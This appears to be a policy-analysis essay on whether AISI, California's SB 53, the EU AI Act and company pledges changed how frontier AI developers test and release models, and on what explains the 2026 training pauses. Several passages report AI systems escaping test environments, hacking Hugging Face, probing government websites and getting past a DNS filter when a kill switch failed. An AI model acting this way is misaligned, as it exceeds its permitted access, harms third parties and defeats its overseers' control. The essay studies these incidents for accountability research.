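Companies can skip testing by AISI because it is voluntary. According to Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, Anthropic for the first time released a model, Mythos 5.1, without submitting it to AISI in September 2026. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. Kelly (2026) relays that report in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* and notes that the companies had launched the models on 22 September.

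The claim that the companies treated AISI's approval as a condition of release fails a hoop test, because Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without that approval. The launch does not rule out the weaker claim that AISI's findings influence companies when the institute has access.

In the United States, the evidence is becoming harder to find. CAISI, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Former officials said that the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House also finalised a voluntary framework for testing advanced models in August 2026 but did not publish it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).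 CAISI could be influencing products more than it did in 2025 without outsiders being able to tell. Outsiders also could not easily check companies' claims about CAISI's findings, such as Anthropic's statement that CAISI had found Fable 5's safeguards extraordinarily strong.

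## Have laws changed what developers publish and release?

A developer can decline to sign a pledge or to submit a model to a safety institute, but it cannot opt out of a law that covers it, which removes most of the selection problem. However, a law usually covers all the leading developers at once, so there is no obvious comparison group. Because laws take effect on known dates and apply only in certain places, an investigator can instead compare what a company published before and after a law took effect, or when it released the same model in different countries.

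### What California requires

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025). Each company must publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, uses outside assessors and protects unreleased models.

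Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* adds that companies must update the framework every year and publish a transparency report before they release or modify a model. The law counts a risk as catastrophic if it could cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Companies must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days and may not make misleading statements about their compliance.

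SB 53 doesn't set a level of safety that models must meet. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called the bill "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Newsom had vetoed in 2024. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists what lawmakers left out, including a requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. Lawmakers also dropped the attorney general's power to write further rules. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that the law became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it.

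A law that requires so little will probably have little effect on companies that already did most of what it requires. The table shows where an effect might still appear.

| Duty | Leading developers' practice before 2026 | Clearest sign of an effect |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework | Several had one | A first framework from a company that had none |
| Follow the framework | Voluntary | A release that managers delay or change to fit the text |
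| Publish a report with each model | Common, with lapses | Fewer late or missing reports |
| Report critical incidents to the state | No such duty | A report of something the company would have kept private |
| Avoid misleading claims about compliance | General consumer law applied | Corrections and more cautious wording |

The third row is the easiest for outsiders to check. Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements* noted that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic regularly published safety reports before the law but sometimes fell behind. Suppose a developer published its reports on time for 8 of 12 models in 2025 and for all 12 in 2026. If it were still late one time in three, it would have less than a 1% chance of publishing all 12 on time. So something would have changed, but the cause could be European law or a larger documentation team rather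 than SB 53.

A company's resistance can also indicate how much a law demands. In December 2025, xAI sued to block a different California law, which requires companies to disclose their training data. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint that the law is a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". A lawsuit costs more than a critical letter, so the suit is good evidence that the law required something xAI would not have done voluntarily. By contrast, Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed.

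### Three developers' documents

Documents from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI changed in different ways around the time SB 53 took effect.

| Developer | What happened | Kind of change | Law most likely to explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published a compliance framework in December 2025 | New document, much of it describing existing practice | SB 53 |
| Anthropic | Separated its own commitments from its advice to the industry in February 2026 | Reworded policy | Unclear |
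| Microsoft | Added loss of control and harmful manipulation to its framework in 2026 | New sections | EU AI Act |
| Microsoft | Kept its statement that the framework began with the Seoul pledge | Unchanged | None |
| OpenAI | Explained in a February 2026 model report when certain safeguards apply | New explanation, with the framework's wording unchanged | Possibly SB 53 |

Microsoft's section on loss of control could be a response to either law, because Brookings' examples of catastrophic risk under California's SB 53 include a model that carries out harmful actions without meaningful human oversight. Of the two laws, only the European one can explain Microsoft's addition on harmful manipulation, because the European code names that risk and none of Brookings' examples resembles it.

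Anthropic's compliance framework is the clearest case of a document that probably would not have been written that way without SB 53. But none of these changes is evidence that a developer delayed a model or added a safeguard because of the law.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came in February 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Altman said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk in OpenAI's framework. The Midas Project argued that the framework required safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI appeared to have released the model without them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

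OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. Its tests suggested the model could not, though it admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, answered that the text didn't look ambiguous.

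The release does not show that SB 53 changed anything, whichever side is right. If the Midas Project is right, the law failed to make OpenAI follow its own framework. If OpenAI is right, the release was lawful, but the company might well have released the model in the same way without the law. The clarification is a more promising sign of the law's influence, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a new reason to explain how it interprets the wording. But OpenAI also wanted to reassure customers. If reports from 2025 show that it was already explaining disputed wording before it faced penalties, the law is a less likely reason for the clarification.

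The California attorney general enforces the law, and penalties could reach millions of dollars. When Nolan asked about the allegation, the attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. The lack of any announced penalty is therefore weak evidence that officials accepted OpenAI's interpretation.

SB 53 could even make frameworks weaker. Tyler Johnston, who founded the Midas Project, said the law requires at minimum that a company adopt a voluntary plan of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it. A company can therefore reduce its legal risk by promising less. To detect this effect, an investigator would look for precise commitments that disappeared from frameworks shortly before or after January 2026, and for legal advice recommending the cuts. The timing of Anthropic's February revision fits this pattern, but competition could have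 led to the same revision.

### An incident outside the law

In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold.

OpenAI disclosed the incident anyway. The claim that SB 53 required the disclosure fails a hoop test. Fear of the law might still have played some part if OpenAI's lawyers were at first unsure whether it applied. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI could not have counted on keeping the attack secret, because the victim, Hugging Face, already knew about it. OpenAI says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other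 Equitable Relief*.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 16 November he sued the company in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). He accuses OpenAI of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

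The first page of the complaint cites California's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Unfair-competition claims can rest on breaches of other statutes, so SB 53 could still play a part in the case. But the state relies mainly on general laws that long predate frontier models. If OpenAI improves its monitoring in 2027, an investigator will have to consider whether this lawsuit, rather than any new AI law, caused the change.

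The lawsuit may also produce better evidence about SB 53 than anything now public. If the state obtains OpenAI's internal messages about testing, they could show whether staff or lawyers cited the law when deciding which safeguards to use. If the exhibits include no messages citing the law, that would be less informative, because the state's lawyers will be looking for evidence of negligence, not of the law's influence.

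### Why OpenAI asked for a stronger law

OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but on 21 August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law, the first major AI company to call for changes to it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). It wanted the law to cover models still in training or evaluation, require developers to monitor those models for potential serious incidents, and strengthen cybersecurity requirements throughout development. *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026) quotes its request that the law "be amended to expand safeguards".

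OpenAI could have had several motives for the reversal, even though it looks like the attack forced the company to change its mind. Each motive should have left different evidence.

| Possible motive | Traces to look for | What is publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| It learned from the attack | An internal review that recommends new legal duties | OpenAI was also rewriting its own safety rules |
| It wanted to limit legal trouble or avoid stricter laws | Drafts that begin after officials threatened action, and narrow wording | State attorneys general had written 17 days earlier, and the wording is narrow |
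| It wanted competitors to face the same costs | Duties that OpenAI had already accepted and competitors had not | Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days after the attack |
| It wanted to repair its reputation | Advice from its communications staff, and little lobbying afterwards | It published the request openly |

State attorneys general warned in their *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), dated 4 August, that OpenAI might have violated state and federal law, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. The letter came early enough to have influenced the request. The subpoena and the lawsuit came too late, though OpenAI may have expected them. Bonta announced an investigation in the same month as the request, so anyone assessing its influence would need to establish which came first.

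OpenAI defined serious incidents as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information. This definition closely matches the attack on Hugging Face, but it would exclude a model that escaped onto the internet without attacking anyone, or one that sabotaged OpenAI's own safety research. A company trying to limit its liability would probably choose narrow wording, but so might a company that sincerely wanted a bill simple enough to pass. If the chance of choosing narrow wording is 0.7 for the first company and 0.4 for the second, the wording is 1.75 times as likely under the first motive, which is too weak to settle which motive OpenAI had.

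*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, notes that in 2023 OpenAI openly advocated licensing for powerful models, a much stricter policy than SB 53. The company then opposed SB 53 when Washington had turned against state regulation of frontier AI. The attack can explain why OpenAI changed its position in August 2026, but not why it had abandoned its earlier support for regulation. Political pressure would explain all three positions, since OpenAI favoured regulation when the public and politicians were worried and resisted it when they were not. But many other explanations would also fit, because there are only three positions to account for.

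OpenAI may have had several of these motives at once. It might have learned that its monitoring was inadequate, decided to improve it, and then seen an advantage in a law that made competitors do the same. The most useful evidence would be dated drafts of the request and a record of OpenAI's later lobbying. Spending money to defend the amendment against attempts to weaken it would be a stronger sign of sincerity than the request itself. If OpenAI supported the amendment publicly but opposed mandatory audits in private, self-protection would be a more likely motive.

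The request is weak evidence of whether SB 53 changed OpenAI's conduct, but it shows that OpenAI considered the existing law too narrow to cover the most serious incident in its recent history. This is consistent with the finding that the law had little influence on how OpenAI tested those models.

### The law's first year

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence. The law relies on companies to design their own risk management and disclose how it works, and it helps officials verify what companies claim. The goal is to give lawmakers enough information to write better rules later.

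By this standard, the law could succeed without changing any release decision, if officials learned something they would not otherwise have known and acted on it. The Hugging Face incident is discouraging because the reporting rules did not require OpenAI to tell the state about it. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues themselves recommend that California ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen the organisations that evaluate models.

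The report also treats the first year as the beginning of implementation and discusses choices that are still unsettled, including which companies the policy should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. Until these are settled, companies have less reason to expect that a vague framework will get them into trouble. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic, another has joined the state office for emergency services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI. The report discloses these moves, and they are a reason to check its recommendations against those of outsiders.

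*Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the law provides no systematic way to verify compliance. California has started to address this, but slowly. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) describes two newer laws. SB 813 sets up a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors, and AB 1405 will require AI auditors to register from 2029. Neither requires developers to accept an audit. In September 2026, Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on these laws and to recommend policies on mandatory verification, auditors based inside companies and emergency shutdowns, with a deadline of 16 November. At the time of the order, California still had no safety standard that a model must meet before release.

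New York and Illinois have followed California. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups the three states' laws together because they all centre on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation, the bill that New York's legislature originally passed in 2025 would also have prohibited companies from releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

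As similar laws spread, their separate effects become harder to see. A developer normally publishes one framework for the whole world, so nobody can compare a California version with a New York version. The most informative clauses will be those that respond to a duty found in only one state's law. The federal government's opposition to state regulation of frontier AI also complicates the analysis, because a company that expects a state law to be overridden may delay spending money to comply with it.

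### Europe's timetable

The EU AI Act took effect in stages, so investigators can look for changes around several dates. Since August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Providers of free open-source models have only the last two duties, unless their models pose a "systemic risk" (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026, *Studying AI Act Mentions*). The Act presumes such a risk when a company has used more than 10²⁵ operations to train a model, which is a tenth of California's threshold. Companies whose models pose a systemic risk have further duties.

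The European Commission gained the power to fine these providers on 2 August 2026. Rules on telling people when they are dealing with AI and on marking AI-generated content began to apply the same day. Generative systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks.

Lawmakers have postponed other parts. *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn, reports that an amending law in force since 27 July 2026 postponed most duties for high-risk AI systems, to December 2027 for some and August 2028 for others. If a company then moved its own deadline for the required documentation by the same amount, the company was probably producing it because of the law. This test applies mainly to companies that sell AI for uses such as medical devices or hiring, since the amending law did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models.

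Mojica-Hanke and colleagues searched Hugging Face for reactions to the Act. The search covered more than 4 million repository descriptions, 1 million discussions and 70 million records of changes, from repositories created up to 2 September 2026. Two people read every match and discarded the false ones, which left only about 1,570 records that mentioned the Act. Most statements in the descriptions were about who was responsible for compliance, often the user, rather than how anyone complied. Some said the Act didn't apply to the model.

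This is good evidence that few people on the platform discuss the Act, but weak evidence that few have responded to it. A developer can add a summary of training data without naming the law that requires it. The search also covered millions of small projects to which the Act barely applies, so the leading companies make up a tiny share of the total. To measure an effect, researchers could compare how many large models had a training-data summary before August 2025 with how many had one a year later, whatever reason their makers gave.

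### One model, several markets

Release dates offer a better comparison than published documents because a company can release the same model on different days in different places. If a company launches a model in the United States in March and in the EU in May, its culture, its staff and the model's abilities are the same for both launches. The main weakness of comparing signatories with non-signatories is that they are different companies, and comparing release dates within one company avoids this.

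GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* (2026) applied this idea to 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers compared release dates in the EU and the UK with those in the United States, then used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each delay or absence.

| Measure | EU | UK |
|---|---|---|
| Releases delayed or withheld, all four companies | 11% | 7% |
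| Releases delayed or withheld, Meta | about 26% | about 15% |
| Longest wait for the top-ranked model | 71 days, web app only | None |
| Public releases delayed or withheld, January to May 2026 | None | None |

The dataset contains 68 delays and absences. The percentages imply about 41 in the EU and 26 in the UK, so the total seems to count a model twice if its developer held it back in both places. GovAI tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56 cases (82%) and attributed nine to other causes, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

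Most of the regulatory cases concerned data protection, especially the use of personal data to train models. *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe* (Figueiredo, 2026) therefore attributes the delays to the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or prevented any release. Products that handle images, sound or live video faced more difficulty than text products.

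The UK has data protection rules similar to the EU's but is outside the AI Act, so comparing release delays in the UK and the EU helps to separate the effects of these two laws.

| Pattern | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Late in both the EU and the UK | Data protection law, or a company that treats Europe as one market |
| Late in the EU only | A law specific to the EU, or stricter enforcement of the shared rules |
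| Web app late, access for programmers on time | A rule or practical problem that concerns consumer products |
| Late everywhere | An unfinished model, or one region's rules holding up the global launch |

OpenAI's video generator Sora shows why the second comparison is useful. Sora launched in late 2024 but was still unavailable in the EU and the UK the following January, when a commentary in Fortune (2025) blamed regulation in both places. The AI Act could not have been the whole reason, because it doesn't apply in the UK and its duties on general-purpose models had not yet taken effect in the EU.

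The 71-day delay was for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. European programmers could use the model through its API (the connection that lets other software call it) on the same day as Americans, but the European public could not use it in the web app. A law that restricted the model itself would have blocked the API too, so the cause must have concerned the consumer service, perhaps how it handled users' personal data or whether it was ready for European customers.

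Some models would arrive late in Europe even if the laws were identical, because launching there may require translation, local payment systems and extra computing power. A company may also blame regulation for a delay because it is lobbying for looser rules and doesn't want to admit that its product wasn't ready, in which case public sources would overstate the role of law. However, GovAI's main conclusion has a fair margin for error, because regulation would remain the main cause of at least half the delays unless 23 or more of the 56 attributions were wrong.

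The comparison can also miss an effect. If European law leads a company to remove personal data from a model before releasing it everywhere, the release dates will be identical and the estimated effect on timing will be zero, although the law has changed the product worldwide. The estimate will also be zero if a company delays its American launch until the European version is ready. The United States also interferes with releases, as it did with the export order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5. GovAI suggests that American security policy may now be a greater barrier to European access than European regulation is.

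A delay also doesn't show whether the law made the product safer. The company may have spent those weeks removing private information from its training data, or waiting for a lawyer to approve an unchanged model. To find out which, researchers would have to compare the versions of the product, or the company's records, from before and after the delay.

The lack of delays in early 2026 is only weak evidence that the AI Act does not delay releases. If the four companies released 20 models in those five months, and the Act had a 10% chance of delaying each one, there would still be a 12% chance of seeing no delays. More importantly, the Commission could not yet fine anybody, so companies may have been willing to launch first and finish their paperwork later. Releases since August 2026 will provide a better test.

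Even those releases may reveal little if companies believe that keeping a model private doesn't exempt them from the Act. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues that the Act may cover models that a company uses internally and never releases. A developer that accepts this argument gains less by withholding a model from European customers, because some of its duties would apply anyway. The Act's effects would then be more likely to appear in documentation and testing than in launch dates.

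### Signing the European code

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose models in July 2025. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on openly released models, describes the code as voluntary guidance that helps developers comply with the EU AI Act, and notes that Mistral reportedly committed to it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI also signed in 2025. xAI accepted only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

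Meta, one of the largest developers, refused to sign the code, while Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it. This allows a comparison that the White House commitments did not. So far, the signatories and Meta have not differed in their public conduct. GovAI found that none of the four delayed or withheld a public release in the EU in the first five months of 2026. Meta had a high rate of delays over the whole period, but this doesn't show that refusing the code changed its behavior, because the code appeared only ten months before the data ended. Long-running disputes over personal data more likely contributed both to Meta's delays and to its distrust of the code.

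The developers that signed the code are not always the ones that have published frameworks, either. Meta had published one before it refused to sign, while Mistral, which signed, had still published none by December 2025. Mistral may have written one for regulators without publishing it.

Any divergence is likely to be small, since Meta must obey the Act whether or not it signs the code. The code affects how a company demonstrates compliance, so its influence is most likely to appear in the documents companies send to the Commission. The Commission can compare Meta's documents with those of the signatories, and since August 2026 it has been able to fine a company whose documents are inadequate.

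## What explains the pauses and the weakened pledges of 2026?

In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic changed their conduct as well as their documents. Both held back training, which delays future products and may let a competitor get ahead. Anthropic also weakened a promise, which shows a point at which the promise no longer constrained the company.

| Date in 2026 | Decision | Company's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
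| 24 February | Anthropic turned some commitments into public targets | Lessons from more than two years of using the policy |
| July and August | OpenAI stopped some research, including two weeks of some reinforcement learning | The attack on Hugging Face and signs that Astra had dangerous cyber abilities |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models | A research model gained limited internet access |
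| 30 November (announced) | Anthropic delayed its next training run by at least six weeks | A higher standard of security and alignment, with no incident behind it |

### Anthropic's rewritten policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause catastrophic harm unless the company had adequate safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) turned some commitments into public targets and opened with a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry. It also introduced regular risk reports and rules for outside review of them.

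Anthropic said it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. A company would probably say this whatever its reasons for rewriting the policy.

| Possible cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Earlier versions reserved the right to drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones | Anthropic had faced competitors since the first version |
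| SB 53 | The law, which penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks, had taken effect 54 days earlier | Anthropic had already written a separate document for its legal duties |
| Share offering | Anthropic announced a draft registration statement about three months later | No public record connects the two |
| Difficulty of the old rules | Anthropic had found its thresholds ambiguous | It had managed to add the stricter safeguards in May 2025 |

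Competition is the most plausible of these explanations, probably combined with the difficulty of the old rules. A developer that stops alone bears the whole disadvantage while its competitors carry on, and the disadvantage grows as they catch up. If competition was the reason, the lack of a law binding every developer helped cause the revision. SB 53 may have made the revision easier, because Anthropic could loosen its voluntary policy without changing the document it had written for California.

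GovAI judged that it is better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments a company won't follow. If Anthropic would have broken the old promise anyway, rewriting it changed little about the company's conduct. Nobody outside the company knows whether it would have. An internal forecast from late 2025 comparing the expected abilities of Anthropic's next models with the safeguards the old policy required would be most likely to settle this. A forecast showing that Anthropic would soon have had to stop training would strongly support competition and difficulty as the causes of the rewrite. Early drafts citing legal advice about SB 53 would instead support the law as the cause.

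The change was still in place in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July and kept the same main chapters.

### OpenAI's first pause

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) describes three stoppages. Immediately after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold when it published the post.

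The attack almost certainly caused the first stoppage. OpenAI halted only work that could have repeated the incident, and general political pressure would have given it no reason to choose those runs. Altman also said the breach had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Axios published this on 30 July, five days before the date on the state attorneys general's letter. The claim that the letter caused the pause Altman described therefore fails a hoop test.

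The hold on the largest run is harder to attribute to the attack alone. On 7 August, OpenAI determined that Astra might have reached "Critical" cyber capability, the highest level in its *Preparedness Framework*. The framework requires safeguards during development for any model at that level, even if OpenAI has no plans to release it. OpenAI had adopted this wording by April 2025, long before it knew about Astra. The hold is therefore one of the better candidates for a case where a company's written policy changed costly conduct, though OpenAI might have held back anyway.

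OpenAI's policy might stem from its pledge in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks it could not keep below its thresholds. But OpenAI published its first framework five months before that summit, and its August post cites the framework and the attack without mentioning any pledge, law or safety institute. If we assume a 70% chance that OpenAI would have mentioned the pledge if it had been important, since honouring a promise looks good, and a 5% chance otherwise, the omission cuts the odds that the pledge was important to about a third of what they were. Dated versions of the framework would show whether OpenAI added the rule about development before or after it began discussing the pledge with governments.

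Neither a planned share offering nor staff pressure explains why only OpenAI paused in August, though either may have influenced both OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that both companies were expected to sell shares to the public, yet Anthropic had said on 14 August that it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. Both companies also faced pressure from staff. Employees of leading developers had signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which asked for the means to slow AI development deliberately. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's Saachi Jain among the signatories.

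OpenAI said the pause came at "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring required extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models used. A company that only wanted good publicity could have chosen something less expensive. This is OpenAI's own account, so records of how it allocated its computing power would be better evidence.

### The September pause and its misleading announcement

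Anyone who followed the news in September would probably have misidentified the cause of OpenAI's next pause. On Friday 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly over the summer while searching US government websites. Hours later it said that it had paused training. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reported the two announcements together and described growing pressure from lawmakers.

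OpenAI had started the pause on 20 September, five days before it disclosed those incidents. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), the company's incident report linked the decision to an escape that same day. An internal research model had found a gap in the filter on DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses, and the kill switch had failed. The public disclosure therefore can't have caused the pause, though managers may already have known about the government websites.

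The pause began on the same day as the escape, which is strong evidence that the escape triggered it. If political pressure had made OpenAI certain to pause at some point in September or October, the chance of the pause starting on that particular day would have been 1 in 61. If the escape was the trigger, the chance of a same-day pause might have been 70%. The likelihood ratio is about 43, or 16 decibels. OpenAI's later changes also match the faults. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, frontier training now runs without live internet access, and a central system can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

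It is less clear why OpenAI stopped training for eleven days when it might have repaired the filter and carried on. After the Hugging Face attack, another escape would have looked much worse, and California's attorney general was already investigating the company. OpenAI had also adopted a new rule in August. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), staff must pause the run if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm. The escape, the legal pressure and the new rule could all have been necessary for the pause, which would make them congruent causes.

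The messages that OpenAI's staff exchanged on 20 September would probably show which of these mattered. If an engineer stopped the run under the August rule and executives later extended the pause on legal advice, then the rule caused the pause and the investigation prolonged it. If a log shows only the engineer's order and a list of repairs, outside pressure is much less likely to have played a part.

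### A delay without an incident

Anthropic's delay is the hardest of these decisions to explain, because nothing visible forced it. Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. He said Anthropic wanted better protection for the next model's weights and better alignment, meaning that the model behaves as its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's denial that any safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, led to the decision.

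Archimedes, a commenter on StanislavKrym's post, wondered whether Anthropic had relabelled an ordinary gap between training runs. The company's other measures make this less likely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others. An ordinary gap would not require any of this. If the chance of such large transfers was 50% with a real change of priorities and 10% with a relabelled gap, the transfers make the odds of a real change five times higher. Anthropic's schedule for its computing clusters would be stronger evidence, since it would show whether managers had booked a pretraining run for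 November and, if so, when they cancelled it.

Even if the delay was real, several outside influences could have prompted it.

| Possible cause | What is publicly known | Record that would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Share offering | The shares began trading 11 days before the announcement | Lawyers' notes on whether to tell investors about the delay |
| Expected federal law | Power in Congress was about to shift, and Amodei proposed a law in the same essay | Lobbying plans that mention the delay |
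| METR's assessment | METR reported faster AI research earlier that month | Minutes that cite its findings |
| Copying OpenAI | OpenAI had paused twice | Notes comparing the companies' standards |
| Staff pressure | Senior staff had signed the petition | Messages about possible resignations or demands from employees |
| White House Accord | Amodei connects it with outside evaluators, not with delays | Advice on how to comply with the accord |

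The share offering may explain the timing of the announcement better than it explains the delay itself. Investors might have paid less if they had learned of a delay just before the sale. But ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. If the delay caused the rise, slowing down cost shareholders less than it appeared to, but one day's price can't establish that the delay was the cause. The date of the decision matters more. If managers decided on the delay before the shares began trading, the company's lawyers would probably have discussed whether investors needed to know, and those discussions should have left dated records.

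The prospect of legislation is a more plausible explanation. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, notes that calls for new restrictions on AI development were growing in Washington. Amodei presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as a "demonstration of our belief" in the principles of the law he proposed. This suggests the company wanted to influence legislation, which is different from preparing to obey it. Without the prospect of a law, Anthropic would have had less reason to demonstrate that belief, but it might still have wanted better security.

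Anthropic's position had also changed since August, when it said its safeguards made a pause unnecessary. In November it said it had decided to require a higher standard than it had then met. An investigator should therefore find out who proposed the new standard, and whether they did so before METR delivered its findings. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing to its own disadvantage, but adds that circumstances sometimes compel it to act in ways that are not obvious. The public evidence cannot rule out either a voluntary decision or a forced one here.

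### Six weeks of delay, two or three days of effect

Even if an outside measure did cause Anthropic's six-week delay, the benefit might be small. Modelling by the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, gave a median estimate that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or 5% to 7% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). Anthropic's research continues during the delay, so much of its progress happens anyway.

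Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic hoped to achieve. If the extra weeks keep a thief from stealing the next model's weights, they may be worth far more than three days of slower progress.

Anthropic's other new restriction sounds milder than the pretraining delay but may matter more. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on improving future models. This wait recurs with each such model, whereas the pretraining delay happens once. Lifland estimates that if the rule applied throughout a period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Investigators choosing which change to trace should therefore consider this restriction too, even though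 the pretraining delay attracted the headlines.

### The withdrawal test

All these cases concern what happened when pressure on developers grew. It can be just as useful to check whether a practice survives after the outside pressure that supposedly supports it has gone (the withdrawal test). If a developer keeps testing its models after a government abandons a pledge on testing, the pledge was probably not what kept the tests going.

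Stopping the tests is usually stronger evidence about the pledge's effect than continuing them. Suppose the invented developer would have a 90% chance of continuing its tests for another year if it had its own reasons to run them. If the pledge had been sustaining the tests, the chance might still be 40%, because staff are used to running them and customers expect them. Stopping would then multiply the odds that the pledge was sustaining the tests by six, while continuing would divide those odds by only 2.25.

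The test shows what sustains a practice, which may differ from what started it. A pledge might lead a company to hire a testing team, and the team might then defend its work well enough that the pledge is no longer needed. The company would keep testing after the pledge was withdrawn, even though it would never have started without the pledge. The test also fails if another pressure replaces the first, or if the company expects the old pressure to return.

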